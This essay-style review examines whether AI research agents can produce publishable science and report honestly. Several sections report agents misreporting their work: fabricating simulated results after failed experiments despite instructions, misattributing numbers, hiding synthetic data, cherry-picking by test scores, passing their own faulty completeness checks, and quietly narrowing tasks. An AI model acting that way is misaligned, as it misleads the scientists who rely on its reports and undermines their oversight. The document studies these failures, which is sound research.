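Schwartz thinks that models are already creative but lack "taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to lead somewhere. *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports his disagreement with Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, who was giving his personal views. Schwartz spoke just before Ginsberg at a meeting of the American Physical Society in Denver in March 2026.

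Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. He argued that their number of parameters grows about tenfold each year, while people hardly get smarter. This is weak evidence about taste, because nothing shows that a model with ten times the parameters chooses better questions. Ginsberg replied that asking questions is the essence of physics and "at least so far, 100% our domain". He said that models give the consensus answer to hard questions, while physicists do their best work when they depart from the consensus.

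In the gluon project, physicists were the ones who doubted the textbook result of zero, and Claude Opus 4.6 needed a hint to find the exception when Krys tested it. Both facts support Ginsberg's view about questions. But GPT-5.2 had no consensus formula to repeat, which counts against Ginsberg's view about answers.

Both men also independently predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade. A fair test would have physicists rank questions from models and colleagues without knowing the source, then wait several years to see which ones led to anything.

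## Can AI take a project from question to publishable paper?

At many computer-science conferences, reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them. In 2025 several companies used this blind review to test AI systems that write whole papers, and reviewers accepted a few of the papers. In 2026 three groups of researchers ran stricter tests. They gave AI agents research questions from scientists' own projects, let them work for hours or days, and judged the finished papers by the scientists' standards. Most of the papers failed, although the newest agents came considerably closer to passing than those released only months earlier.

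### Papers that passed peer review

Sakana's AI Scientist covers more of a project than the supervised systems did. It thinks up an idea, searches the literature, plans and runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. Its creators submitted some of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with the organiser's consent. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), which also appeared in *Nature*, reports that one submission scored above the average acceptance threshold for human papers at a workshop. That submission was the first paper written entirely by AI to pass a peer review, "albeit one with a lower bar", since workshops accept work that the main conference would reject.

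Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Sakana had submitted three papers and, by prior agreement, withdrew the one that was accepted. Autoscience, another company, announced in 2025 that an ICLR workshop had accepted papers by its system, Carl. Intology reported that a paper by its system, Zochi, was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, which are harder to get into than a workshop. People helped prepare Zochi's manuscript, reviewed it before submission and helped reply to the reviewers.

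Peer review in this field depends partly on chance, even at the best conferences. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

Writing a paper with AI is also cheap, so a company can submit many. Suppose a weak paper has a one-in-five chance of acceptance at a workshop (an invented figure). A company that submits three such papers has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of at least one acceptance, and with ten papers the chance is 89%. The company could then announce the acceptance without mentioning the rejections. Sakana's result is more informative than most because readers know that the other two papers missed the threshold.

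A workshop acceptance therefore shows that a system can sometimes write a paper good enough for reviewers who spend a few hours on it. It is much weaker evidence that the findings are correct. NeurIPS tells even its main-conference reviewers to examine the core arguments without verifying every line, and few reviewers of any paper would compare the text with the code and experimental records.

### Six days on an unpublished question

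Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who would be much harder to fool. In their method, called shadow evaluation, they give an agent the main question of a study that is not yet public. The study's authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the authors have already spent months on the question.

They tried this with two NeurIPS submissions that some of them had helped write. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. For the second, the agent had to design a detector that would warn users when new data differed too much from the old.

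Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, processors for experiments and $3,000 to spend on the model. David Africa, an author of the personas study, called the experiments in the agent's paper "bizarre, and hard to understand". That paper scored two out of six, a rejection, and the paper on data tables scored one, a strong rejection.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five reasons for the failures.

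1. Poor judgement of what is publishable. Both agents began with reasonable hypotheses, then dropped them after tests on small sets of examples that they had made up or picked by hand. The second agent tried a few possible warning signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a huge leap".

2. Uncreative responses to problems. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. An agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed a better experiment.

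3. Failure to start again. The second agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before its original deadline, but spent them on a paper about why the approaches didn't work.

4. Poor use of time and money. The first agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

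5. Forgotten instructions. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration early on and later ignored them. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

An agent like this might have done the botany student's first autumn of work quite well. It could have scored the photographs, and its AI reviewer might even have flagged the temperature. But it would probably have added a paragraph about the warmer street and submitted the paper, whereas the student spent another autumn on a better comparison.

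The agents did all the engineering without help, except for one bug in the harness that the researchers had to fix. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors. Each set of authors also found a minor result interesting. The personas agent, for instance, found that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harm, did not make it misbehave more widely.

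Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, to check whether the first harness had caused the problems. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for writing the paper. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had mostly worked without one. But it still ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

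### Fifteen follow-up papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of the same kind, graded differently. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, were asked to propose follow-ups to their own papers. They chose 15 directions that, as far as they knew, nobody had published, and that would deserve publication if done well. Each scientist also stated in advance what a successful paper would have to achieve. The subjects ranged from quantum computing to human colour vision, and all the experiments could run on a computer.

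One of the original papers describes how a program can choose where an X-ray experiment should take its next measurement. The follow-up was to invent a method that needs fewer measurements. For the top rating, the new method had to match the accuracy of two older methods with at most half as many measurements, on at least four of five test problems. About half of the other directions had no such target. One was to find out how much noise a quantum computer could tolerate before a particular method stopped working. The agent had to decide which experiments to run.

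Nine agents each wrote one paper on each of the 15 directions, for a total of 135. For each direction, they had the original paper with its code and data, could search the web, and had no time limit. For six of the directions, they also had eight powerful graphics processors. If an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times and told it to check what was missing. The papers took an average of about 14 hours each.

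A paper had to satisfy three conditions:

- Integrity: the paper contains no invented or unverifiable claims, and its numbers match the records of the experiments.
- Completeness: the agent has supplied everything the task required, including code and logs.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the standard that the scientist set.

Each condition consists of many items, which an AI judge rated. Under the strict grading, a paper meets a condition only if it gets the highest rating on every item, while under the lenient grading 90% of the items are enough. Each cell in the table below shows how many of a model's 15 papers passed the strict grading, followed by how many passed the lenient one.

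| Model | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Each of four other models | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

None of the 135 papers fully met the scientist's standard, so none satisfied all three conditions. Astra wrote the only paper that passed both integrity and completeness. Astra's papers met 98% of the integrity items and 84% of the items about the research direction, while those of the weakest agent, which ran GLM-5.3, met 54% and 44%.

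The integrity results are the most worrying, because 114 of the 135 papers failed. In 90 of them the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not. Many papers had more than one fault. A scientist who received such a paper would have to check every number against the logs before using any of it.

Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as "not honest", which is probably too strong for some of them. A forgotten change to the code can make a paper fail their integrity check even if the agent never tried to mislead anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the check on all 15 of its papers, but Kirgis and colleagues, who looked for different things, found no sign that the same model had hidden or misrepresented results in their two projects. They caught subordinate agents inventing or misreporting results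 five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, corrected every case.

To find out why the agents stopped short, Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent accepted weak evidence that its work was correct or complete. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to run four types of experiment at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiment runs from the same faulty schedule, so the program reported that all 41 were complete. The agent still relied on this report when it later reviewed its work.

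In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote the paper anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was trying to develop a better way to model the forces between atoms in metals. After many attempts, its method still needed too much data and did worse than the old one on all three metals it had to be transferred to. The agent described the shortfall in the paper and checked that its records were in order. In 21 runs, the agent gave itself a smaller task, such as fewer experiments or an easier comparison.

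A negative result can be good science, and a researcher may have to stop when the money runs out. These agents had no time limit, but a given agent's long runs scored no better on average than its short ones.

### Fifty-six physics projects

You, Ke and colleagues (2026) built *FrontierPhysics* from projects that scientists had already finished, so that they could also check whether an agent got the right answer. Forty-two physicists based the 56 tasks on their own research in nine areas, including astrophysics, fluid dynamics and quantum information. The original projects took more than 8,000 hours in total, or roughly 140 hours each, while an agent has at most ten hours per task.

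The instructions resemble what a professor might tell a student at the start of a project. In one task, the agent must find the laser setting at which a chain of strontium atoms switches from a disordered state to an ordered one. It can take measurements on a simulated device that holds at most three atoms. The agent therefore has to build a model from these measurements, simulate much longer chains, and learn from the literature how to correct for the ends of the chain. It must hand in its numbers and a paper that explains them.

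A program called the verifier compares the agent's numbers with the physicists' own. An AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, then judges the paper and the record of the run against a rubric written for the task. Some of the criteria are blockers, which a paper must meet to be scientifically valid. In the strontium task, for example, one blocker requires the agent to identify the general family that the phase transition belongs to. An attempt passes if the verifier accepts its numbers and it meets every blocker.

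The other criteria measure quality. Each has a weight *w* from 1 to 10 and a rating *s* of 0, 1 or 2. An attempt that passes gets this score out of 100:

score = 100 × (sum of *w* × *s*) / (2 × sum of *w*)

If two criteria have weights of 8 and 2 and receive ratings of 2 and 1, the score is 100 × (16 + 2) / 20 = 90. An attempt that fails the verifier or even one blocker scores 0, which You et al. take to mean that the paper isn't publishable.

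They tested 22 models, and each made three attempts at every task, for 168 attempts in all. Five of the results are below.

| Model | Passed the verifier | Passed overall | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% | 27% | 25 of 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39% | 23% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 32% | 8% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20% | 7% | 7 |

The best model, Opus 5.5, passed 46 of its 168 attempts. Its lead over Astra could be due to chance, but its pass rate is nearly three times that of Opus 5. AI will probably surpass these results soon.

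Attempts that passed also scored well on the rubric. Opus 5.5's passing attempts averaged about 95, which is its overall average score of 26.0 divided by its pass rate of 27.4%. But failed papers could score well on the rubric too. In the first round of grading, Astra's 168 attempts would have averaged 83 if the verifier and blockers hadn't counted, even though only 25 passed.

Astra had solved 98% of the unpublished calculations in TheoPhysEval, so it seems unlikely that it scored 23% here because of a lack of physics knowledge. The task authors and a team of physicists read all 168 of Astra's attempts at a slightly lower reasoning setting and labelled the causes of failure, often more than one per attempt. Of the 143 failed attempts, 48% lacked rigorous reasoning, 34% lacked physical intuition, 27% had problems with the literature, 26% missed or misunderstood instructions, and a smaller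 share got the physics wrong.

A cosmology task shows what they meant by a lack of rigour. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred distance between galaxies, and Astra wrote a program to measure it. The program gave a precise distance even when the data contained no such pattern. On a polymer task, Astra kept a rule with the wrong sign and adjusted other parameters to compensate. It claimed to have validated the model, but an appendix to the same paper described the unresolved problem. A year earlier, Schwartz had caught Claude adjusting parameters in much the same way.

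Physical intuition is harder to define. You et al. give the example of an experiment on highly excited atoms, in which the agent listed sources of error but left out the decay of the atoms, although it presumably had this information. A physicist in the field would have thought of decay at once, because it is one of the first things to go wrong in the laboratory.

The same AI reviewer scored the physicists' own papers for the 33 tasks where they were available. These papers averaged 96.2% on the quality criteria that could apply to a manuscript. The high score is reassuring but not surprising, since the rubric writers had usually worked on the papers.

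On 19 of these tasks, at least one blocker applied to a manuscript. On three of the 19, the physicists' own paper failed a blocker and would have scored 0 under the rule for agents. Astra passed one of those three tasks, about the behaviour of a magnetic chain, on all three attempts. On another, about controlling atoms with holograms, the physicists who read Astra's three attempts concluded that all of them had failed unfairly. A few of the blockers probably need rewriting.

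### Does all-or-nothing grading explain the failures?

A score of zero under strict grading is much less surprising when the rubric is long. Suppose a rubric has 40 independent items and a paper has an 84% chance of meeting each one, which is about Astra's average on the research direction in *Into the Unknown*. The chance of meeting all 40 is 0.84⁴⁰, or about one in a thousand. Even a careful author who meets each item 98% of the time would fail about 55% of the time, because 0.98⁴⁰ is about 45%. The number 40 is invented and real items are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

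Some of the requirements also matter more than others. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 papers lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan time-stamped before the experiments, but journals publish many papers whose authors never wrote such a plan. The judge recorded missed scientific targets for only 83 papers.

Lee and colleagues reply that the agents knew all the requirements from the start. An agent that omits a log after being clearly told to keep one has still failed to do what the scientist wanted. The lenient grading also gives the agents considerable leeway, and under it, at most four of Astra's 15 papers could have met all three conditions. That is the fairer result to quote, and it is well above zero for papers produced without supervision.

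### Can AI judges grade these papers?

*Into the Unknown* used Astra as the judge, so Astra graded its own papers. Bias toward its own work would inflate Astra's lead over the other models, but it can't explain why Astra rated none of its own papers good enough, unless Astra also grades all papers too harshly.

You et al. tested for favouritism by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade attempts by Astra and by Opus 5.5 itself. Opus 5.5 passed 26 of Astra's attempts, while the usual reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 25. Opus 5.5 passed 44 of its own attempts, and Sol passed 37 of them. An AI judge may well grade its own model more leniently, but the difference is too small to change the overall results.

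Lee and colleagues compared their judge with the scientists who had proposed the directions. Each scientist read three AI papers without knowing which model had written them. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and the judge agreed with all of them. They also listed 133 major weaknesses of the kind a journal reviewer would raise. The rubrics covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of those covered. Agreement was lower, at 64%, on criticisms of scientific quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without using it to explain the new method, while the judge gave the paper credit for discussing that work.

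None of the papers in this comparison was by Astra, whose work was the most likely to meet the standard. The comparison also starts from faults that the scientists had found, so it shows that the judge finds most of those faults, but it can't show how often the judge fails a paper for something a scientist would accept.

The audit of Astra's physics attempts does measure that kind of error. Nine of the 143 failures were unfair, because of mistakes by the AI reviewer or flaws in the tasks, such as tolerances that were too tight. Correcting these by hand raises Astra's pass rate at that setting from 15% to 20%. You et al. also fixed the faulty tasks, reran or regraded the affected attempts, and got almost the same rate. They couldn't correct the other models' results by hand because nobody had audited those attempts.

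### Biased reviewers and small samples

The human reviewers in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves, and people who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. Kirgis and colleagues concede both points but reply that the papers were "unambiguously of poor quality". They have released the reviews, along with the logs and paper for the project that is now public, so other experts can check. The AI reviewers had no rival paper to defend and made many of the same criticisms, which gives Kirgis and colleagues some support. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognise bad papers or reject everything.

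In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for a position in the debate over whether AI will soon improve itself without people. Some of the core team think runaway self-improvement is unlikely, and the agents' failure fits that view. They recruited co-authors who disagree with them, and want to include opponents in the core team next time. The co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had settled on a conclusion early and stuck to it.

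Two projects is also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they saw the same kinds of failure in all five of their runs, including two pilots and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two studies provide stronger support because they are based on reading far more logs, from other fields of science. In those studies too, agents checked their work too leniently and carried on with an approach after it had failed.

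The scores of one and two out of six may no longer apply. In *Into the Unknown*, Opus 4.8 met 60% of the items about the research direction, while the newer Opus 5.5 met 80%. Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the evaluations with newer models.

### How would people have done?

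None of the three studies had people do the same work under the same conditions. A physicist who needed 140 hours for a project probably couldn't finish it in ten, and many doctoral students would struggle to write a follow-up to someone else's paper in two weeks. The agents fell short of what experienced scientists expect of a finished paper, but it is unknown whether a second-year student would have come closer.

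A useful comparison would give a student and an agent the same question and let each work for as long as they normally would. The agent would be much cheaper. An attempt by Opus 5.5 at one of the physics tasks cost $27 on average and took about two and a half hours. At its pass rate, each passing paper costs roughly $100, which would pay for very few of the 140 hours.

The $100 doesn't include the work of finding the good paper. Because physicists already knew the right numbers, You and colleagues could pick out the 46 successes. A professor with a new question would get three or four papers for the same money, all similarly formatted and confidently worded, and would have to work out which one, if any, was right.

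## Do AI research agents report truthfully what they did?

A professor who asks a postdoc to run an experiment usually reads the report, asks a few questions and builds on the result without repeating the experiment. If she had to check every number against the raw files, delegating the work would save her little time. So an AI system could solve problems as well as a postdoc and still be unfit for a postdoc's job if its reports were unreliable.

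Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that scientists can never hand over responsibility to an agent, because an agent can't be morally responsible for a paper. The people who use it must therefore oversee its work, disclose what it did and answer questions about the result. How closely they need to oversee it depends on how often its reports are wrong, and in what way.

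In *Into the Unknown*, 114 of 135 papers by AI agents failed an integrity check. But a paper could fail either because the agent had invented a result or because it had copied a real one into the wrong row of a table.

### Misattributed numbers

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same papers to find out which was more common. The benchmark's organisers had released the agents' working files and all 540 verdicts of the AI judge, which graded each paper four times. The papers did worst on checks that compared them with the agents' code and records. In typical cases, an agent reported 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320, or ten repeats when it had run nine. The papers almost never failed checks for outright cheating, such as typing a result directly into the code.

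The team then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. For each number, an annotator saw the sentence or table cell it appeared in and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could also search the other files. The annotators did not see the verdicts of a checking program the team wrote.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for what the paper describes | 158 |
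| Wrong source | The value belongs to a different experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a result | A setting, or a mistake in extracting the number | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were misattributed, or 81% after adjusting for how the team chose the sample. The adjusted figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all results lacked proper support, so about one result in four or five was misattributed.

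One paper, for example, reported that its new method reached a fidelity of 0.9992, where 1 is perfect. In the agent's files, that score belongs to the baseline, the method that the new one was meant to improve on. Another paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57. In the files, 1.57 was the time in seconds that one step of a program took.

Unlike an invented number, a misattributed number comes from a real experiment, but one that measured something else. Misattribution is easier to repair, because the right number may be in the same folder. It can also be harder to notice, since a reader who searches the files for 1.57 will find it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this kind of search and found that it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

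They conclude that the typical failure is poor record-keeping, but the evidence only partly supports this. Their sample excludes whole numbers, so it can't include false claims about how many repeats an agent ran. Crediting a new method with the baseline's score also may not be an innocent mistake, even though the score is real. Honest mistakes should make a new method look worse about as often as better, which someone could check by counting how often each happens.

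Both annotators belonged to the team. The second labelled 48 of the numbers without seeing the first's labels, and the two agreed on 94%. When the first annotator relabelled 20 numbers, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the study may slightly undercount misattribution.

### Invented results in 2025

An earlier test, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. The figure comes from ten machine-learning tasks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attempted with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI judges concluded that the results of eight tasks came from made-up or placeholder data. With only ten tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

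The logs of one task show that the agent's experiment failed to run, so it generated simulated results and wrote the paper as if the experiment had worked. Agents did this even when they were explicitly instructed not to fabricate results. Human reviewers noticed some cases because the numbers were implausible, such as a score of 0.65 where random choices should have given about 0.5. The AI judges found more, because they could read the code and logs.

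### Four traps for AI scientists

Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and two colleagues set traps for two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and Sakana's AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025). They invented a puzzle so that the answers wouldn't already be available to the systems. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each string of coloured shapes, and the system has to develop a method that predicts which. The team controlled the data, so they knew what an honest result could look like.

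The first trap was meant to catch systems that look at the test answers. The team flipped 20% or 30% of the answers at random, so even someone who knew the rule would score only about 80% or 70%. AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs, though it hadn't looked at the answers. In these runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes didn't say so. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and didn't disclose it either time. The reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping.

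In the second trap, the systems had to pick four of 20 datasets whose names gave no hint of their difficulty. AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18% of the time, which rose to 47% when it could see the best existing score on each dataset. Agent Laboratory usually picked the first four on the list, regardless of which datasets they were.

The third trap offered two equally valid measures of success, and the team had made one less flattering than the other. Neither system favoured the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory reported only the measure that came first in the instructions, even if it made the result look worse. AI Scientist v2 often replaced both with measures of its own, which is careless but not obviously dishonest.

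The fourth trap gave the clearest evidence of bias. Both systems have a component that chooses which experiment to develop or report. The team showed it five finished experiments, then swapped their test scores so that the experiment with the worst results in development had the best test score. AI Scientist v2 never chose this experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Researchers are supposed to use test data only once, at the end, because choosing experiments by their test scores favors lucky results.

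Shah presented the results at a research-integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. Library Learning Space (2026) reproduces the opening of a report in *Science*, which lists "making up data" among the systems' offences. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* says the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The preprint describes undisclosed synthetic data, but it doesn't establish that unexpected results were the reason for it.

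Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were "worth taking seriously" and added that such systems already carry many disclaimers about human oversight, according to NDTV. NDTV also quotes Jeff Clune as saying that nobody was advocating publishing the systems' outputs as they are. However, reading the finished paper may not be enough oversight. When Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor only the papers, it identified flawed projects with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

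### How twenty failures can produce a success

Running many experiments and reporting only the best is a form of p-hacking. Suppose that a method doesn't work, but each test of it has a 5% chance of suggesting that it does. If an agent runs 20 independent tests, the chance that none of them suggests success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one apparent success is therefore:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

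If a useless method has a one-in-20 chance of succeeding on each run, it will succeed once in 20 runs on average. A reader who sees only the successful run will think it had a one-in-20 chance of being a fluke. With 60 runs, which an agent might finish overnight, the chance of at least one success is 95%.

Researchers can correct for this by setting a stricter standard for each test. If each of the 20 tests has only a 0.25% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is about 5% again. But a reader can apply this correction only if the report includes the number of tests.

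Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a case from InnovationEval, a test Epoch AI published in October 2026. Agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, but mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Epoch corrected for this selection.

### Error, poor bookkeeping and deception

An agent can be wrong without hiding anything. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study in which agents made claims without any supporting evidence in 53% of 619 tasks, such as working out which chemicals are in a solution. This kind of error is the easiest to establish because an outsider can compare the claim with the evidence.

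An agent's files can also show that it attributed a number to the wrong run, but not whether it lost track of its runs or deliberately chose the better score.

Evidence of deception has to show that the agent had the truth available and reported something else. The MLR-Bench logs nearly meet this standard, since the agent's program had failed and its instructions banned fabrication. The InnovationEval transcripts also nearly meet it, since they show that the agents were aware of the selection. Neither proves that the agents intended to mislead. Chen and colleagues suspect that their agent had learned to produce work that looked complete. With AI Scientist v2, the developers are partly at fault because they built a selection component that could see the test scores.

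The professor can't use the number in any of these cases, but what she should do next depends on the cause. Better software can fix an agent's filing but won't do much to stop an agent from filling gaps with invented data. That agent probably needs different training.

### Do newer models misreport less?

The best recent models seem to misreport less. *Into the Unknown* checked whether the text of AI agents' papers matched their code. It found mismatches in none of the checks on GPT-6 Astra's papers, 16% of those on GPT-5.6 Sol's, 28% of those on Claude Opus 5.5's, and 56% to 84% of those on the other six agents' papers. Astra judged all the papers, including its own, but when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them, OpenAI's still had the lowest mismatch rate.

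Their checking program, which uses no AI model, certified 76% of the results in the four Astra papers it could check and 63% of the results in seven Sol papers. It certified only 14% of the results from Opus 5.5, hardly more than for much weaker agents. The AI judge examines only a few numbers per paper, so Opus 5.5 may get its headline results right but be less careful with the rest. Newer models are also not always better. Claude Opus 5 met a smaller share of the integrity criteria than the older Opus 4.8.

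Some agents have been more honest than people expected. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 11 collaborators before their test, and seven predicted p-hacking or cherry-picking. Instead, the agents started with marketable claims and later replaced them with negative results.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger study, co-led by Schmidgall, in which agents from 35 laboratories worked for 12 weeks and reviewed one another. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. One posted an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" (Times Higher Education, *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*). But agents also overstated negative findings, and reviewers who read only the text missed errors in the code.

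### How often do people misreport?

AIhub's *AI can be a powerful tool for scientists* (2025) cites a study in which 8% of Dutch scientists admitted to serious research fraud. This is a poor comparison with the agents' failure rate, which is the share of papers in which the integrity check found any of a long list of faults, many of them minor.

Statcheck, a program that recalculates the statistics in psychology papers, offers a somewhat better comparison with human papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that it checked about 250,000 results and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. It can detect only numbers that contradict each other, so it would miss a consistent set of numbers from the wrong experiment. Human papers might also do badly if auditors could compare every sentence with the researchers' complete files, but researchers seldom release them.

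### Logs, tracing and second judges

Luo and colleagues want journals to require complete logs and code with AI-generated papers. Access to logs and code raised their auditor's accuracy from 51% to 74%, but it still flagged 30% of the sound projects. That would be a problem if most papers were sound. If ten papers in 100 had a flaw, the auditor would flag about eight of them, along with 27 of the 90 sound papers.

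The checking program in *Beyond fabrication* is more cautious. It looks for each number in the result files and compares the words around it in the paper with the label in the file:

score = shared words / (√all words × √words in the paper)

Suppose the passage has nine relevant words and the file's label has four, three of which also appear in the passage. Together they have ten different words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or 0.32. The program requires at least 0.12. It then tries ten slightly different numbers, and if any of them scores as well as the real one, it treats the match as a possible coincidence.

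The annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 results the program certified. But the program certifies only about a quarter of results, and most of the rest are also traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of misconduct. Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. When the program and the model both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases.

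Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 regraded papers on integrity, while Astra had passed six. This shows that the two judges disagree, but not which one is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that automated reviewers tend to overrate AI-written papers and to mark down statements that point out risks. An agent could therefore get a better grade from such a reviewer by leaving out its caveats.

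Preventing false reports may work better than looking for them afterwards. The same survey describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the successes could be verified. Its claims matched the verified results only after its developer built verification into the software. Alfaqeeh and colleagues similarly suggest having a program copy results from the files into the paper instead of having agents retype them. They expect this to remove most misattribution, but it would not detect a badly designed experiment. Every number in the botany student's first draft would have passed such a check, including the nine-day difference, which came from the right photographs.

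## Can AI do science that needs a laboratory?

The botany student needed thermometers and a second autumn to learn how little her first result showed. A mathematician's AI agent can try a hundred ideas overnight, and Lean will reject an invalid step in its proof within seconds. In a laboratory, each test uses materials and often takes days of work, equipment breaks, and a hypothesis that fits everything in the literature may still be false.

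A protein-design project from August 2026 shows how often promising ideas fail. Claude designed 1,320 proteins to stick to particular targets, and laboratory tests confirmed that 354 of them, or about 27%, did, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Raises New Safety Questions*. Claude had already evaluated the designs by computer, so there was some reason to expect the other 966 to work too. About 5% of the proteins failed earlier because the laboratory could not produce them.

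Laboratory successes also differ in how much they prove. An AI may rediscover something already known, which is evidence of ability but adds little to science. It may also propose a new hypothesis that an experiment then supports. The most convincing success is a result that other laboratories repeat or use.

### Hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin

The best-known rediscovery came from Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes biomedical hypotheses. In early 2025, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it why a certain kind of mobile DNA turns up in so many species of bacteria. This DNA can build the shell of a virus but not the tail, which it needs to get into a cell. Penadés's team had worked on the question for years and had an answer not yet published: the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and each tail lets the DNA into different bacteria. After two days, Co-Scientist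 ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses.

The Imperial team chose the question, did the experiments and knew what the answer meant, so Co-Scientist contributed only the hypothesis. Penadés has said that the pieces of the answer had already been published, but in separate papers. A supervisor would still be pleased with a student who put them together. The question was probably easier when Co-Scientist got it than when the team started, though, because by then the team knew which facts mattered.

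Co-Scientist has since done more than rediscover known results. Laboratories have confirmed some of its hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs and about which molecules a drug should target, according to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues. The tests were in vitro, meaning outside a living body.

Robin, a system from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse, also helps with the experiments that test a hypothesis. People gave it a disease, dry macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of vision. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that Robin searched the literature, identified a possible drug, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data. Its approach was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. People tested the first drugs on cultured cells, and Robin used the results to choose the next ones. The second round pointed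 to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan.

That hypothesis is new and has laboratory support, but only from cells in a dish. Many drugs that work in a dish fail in patients, so Robin has found only a candidate treatment.

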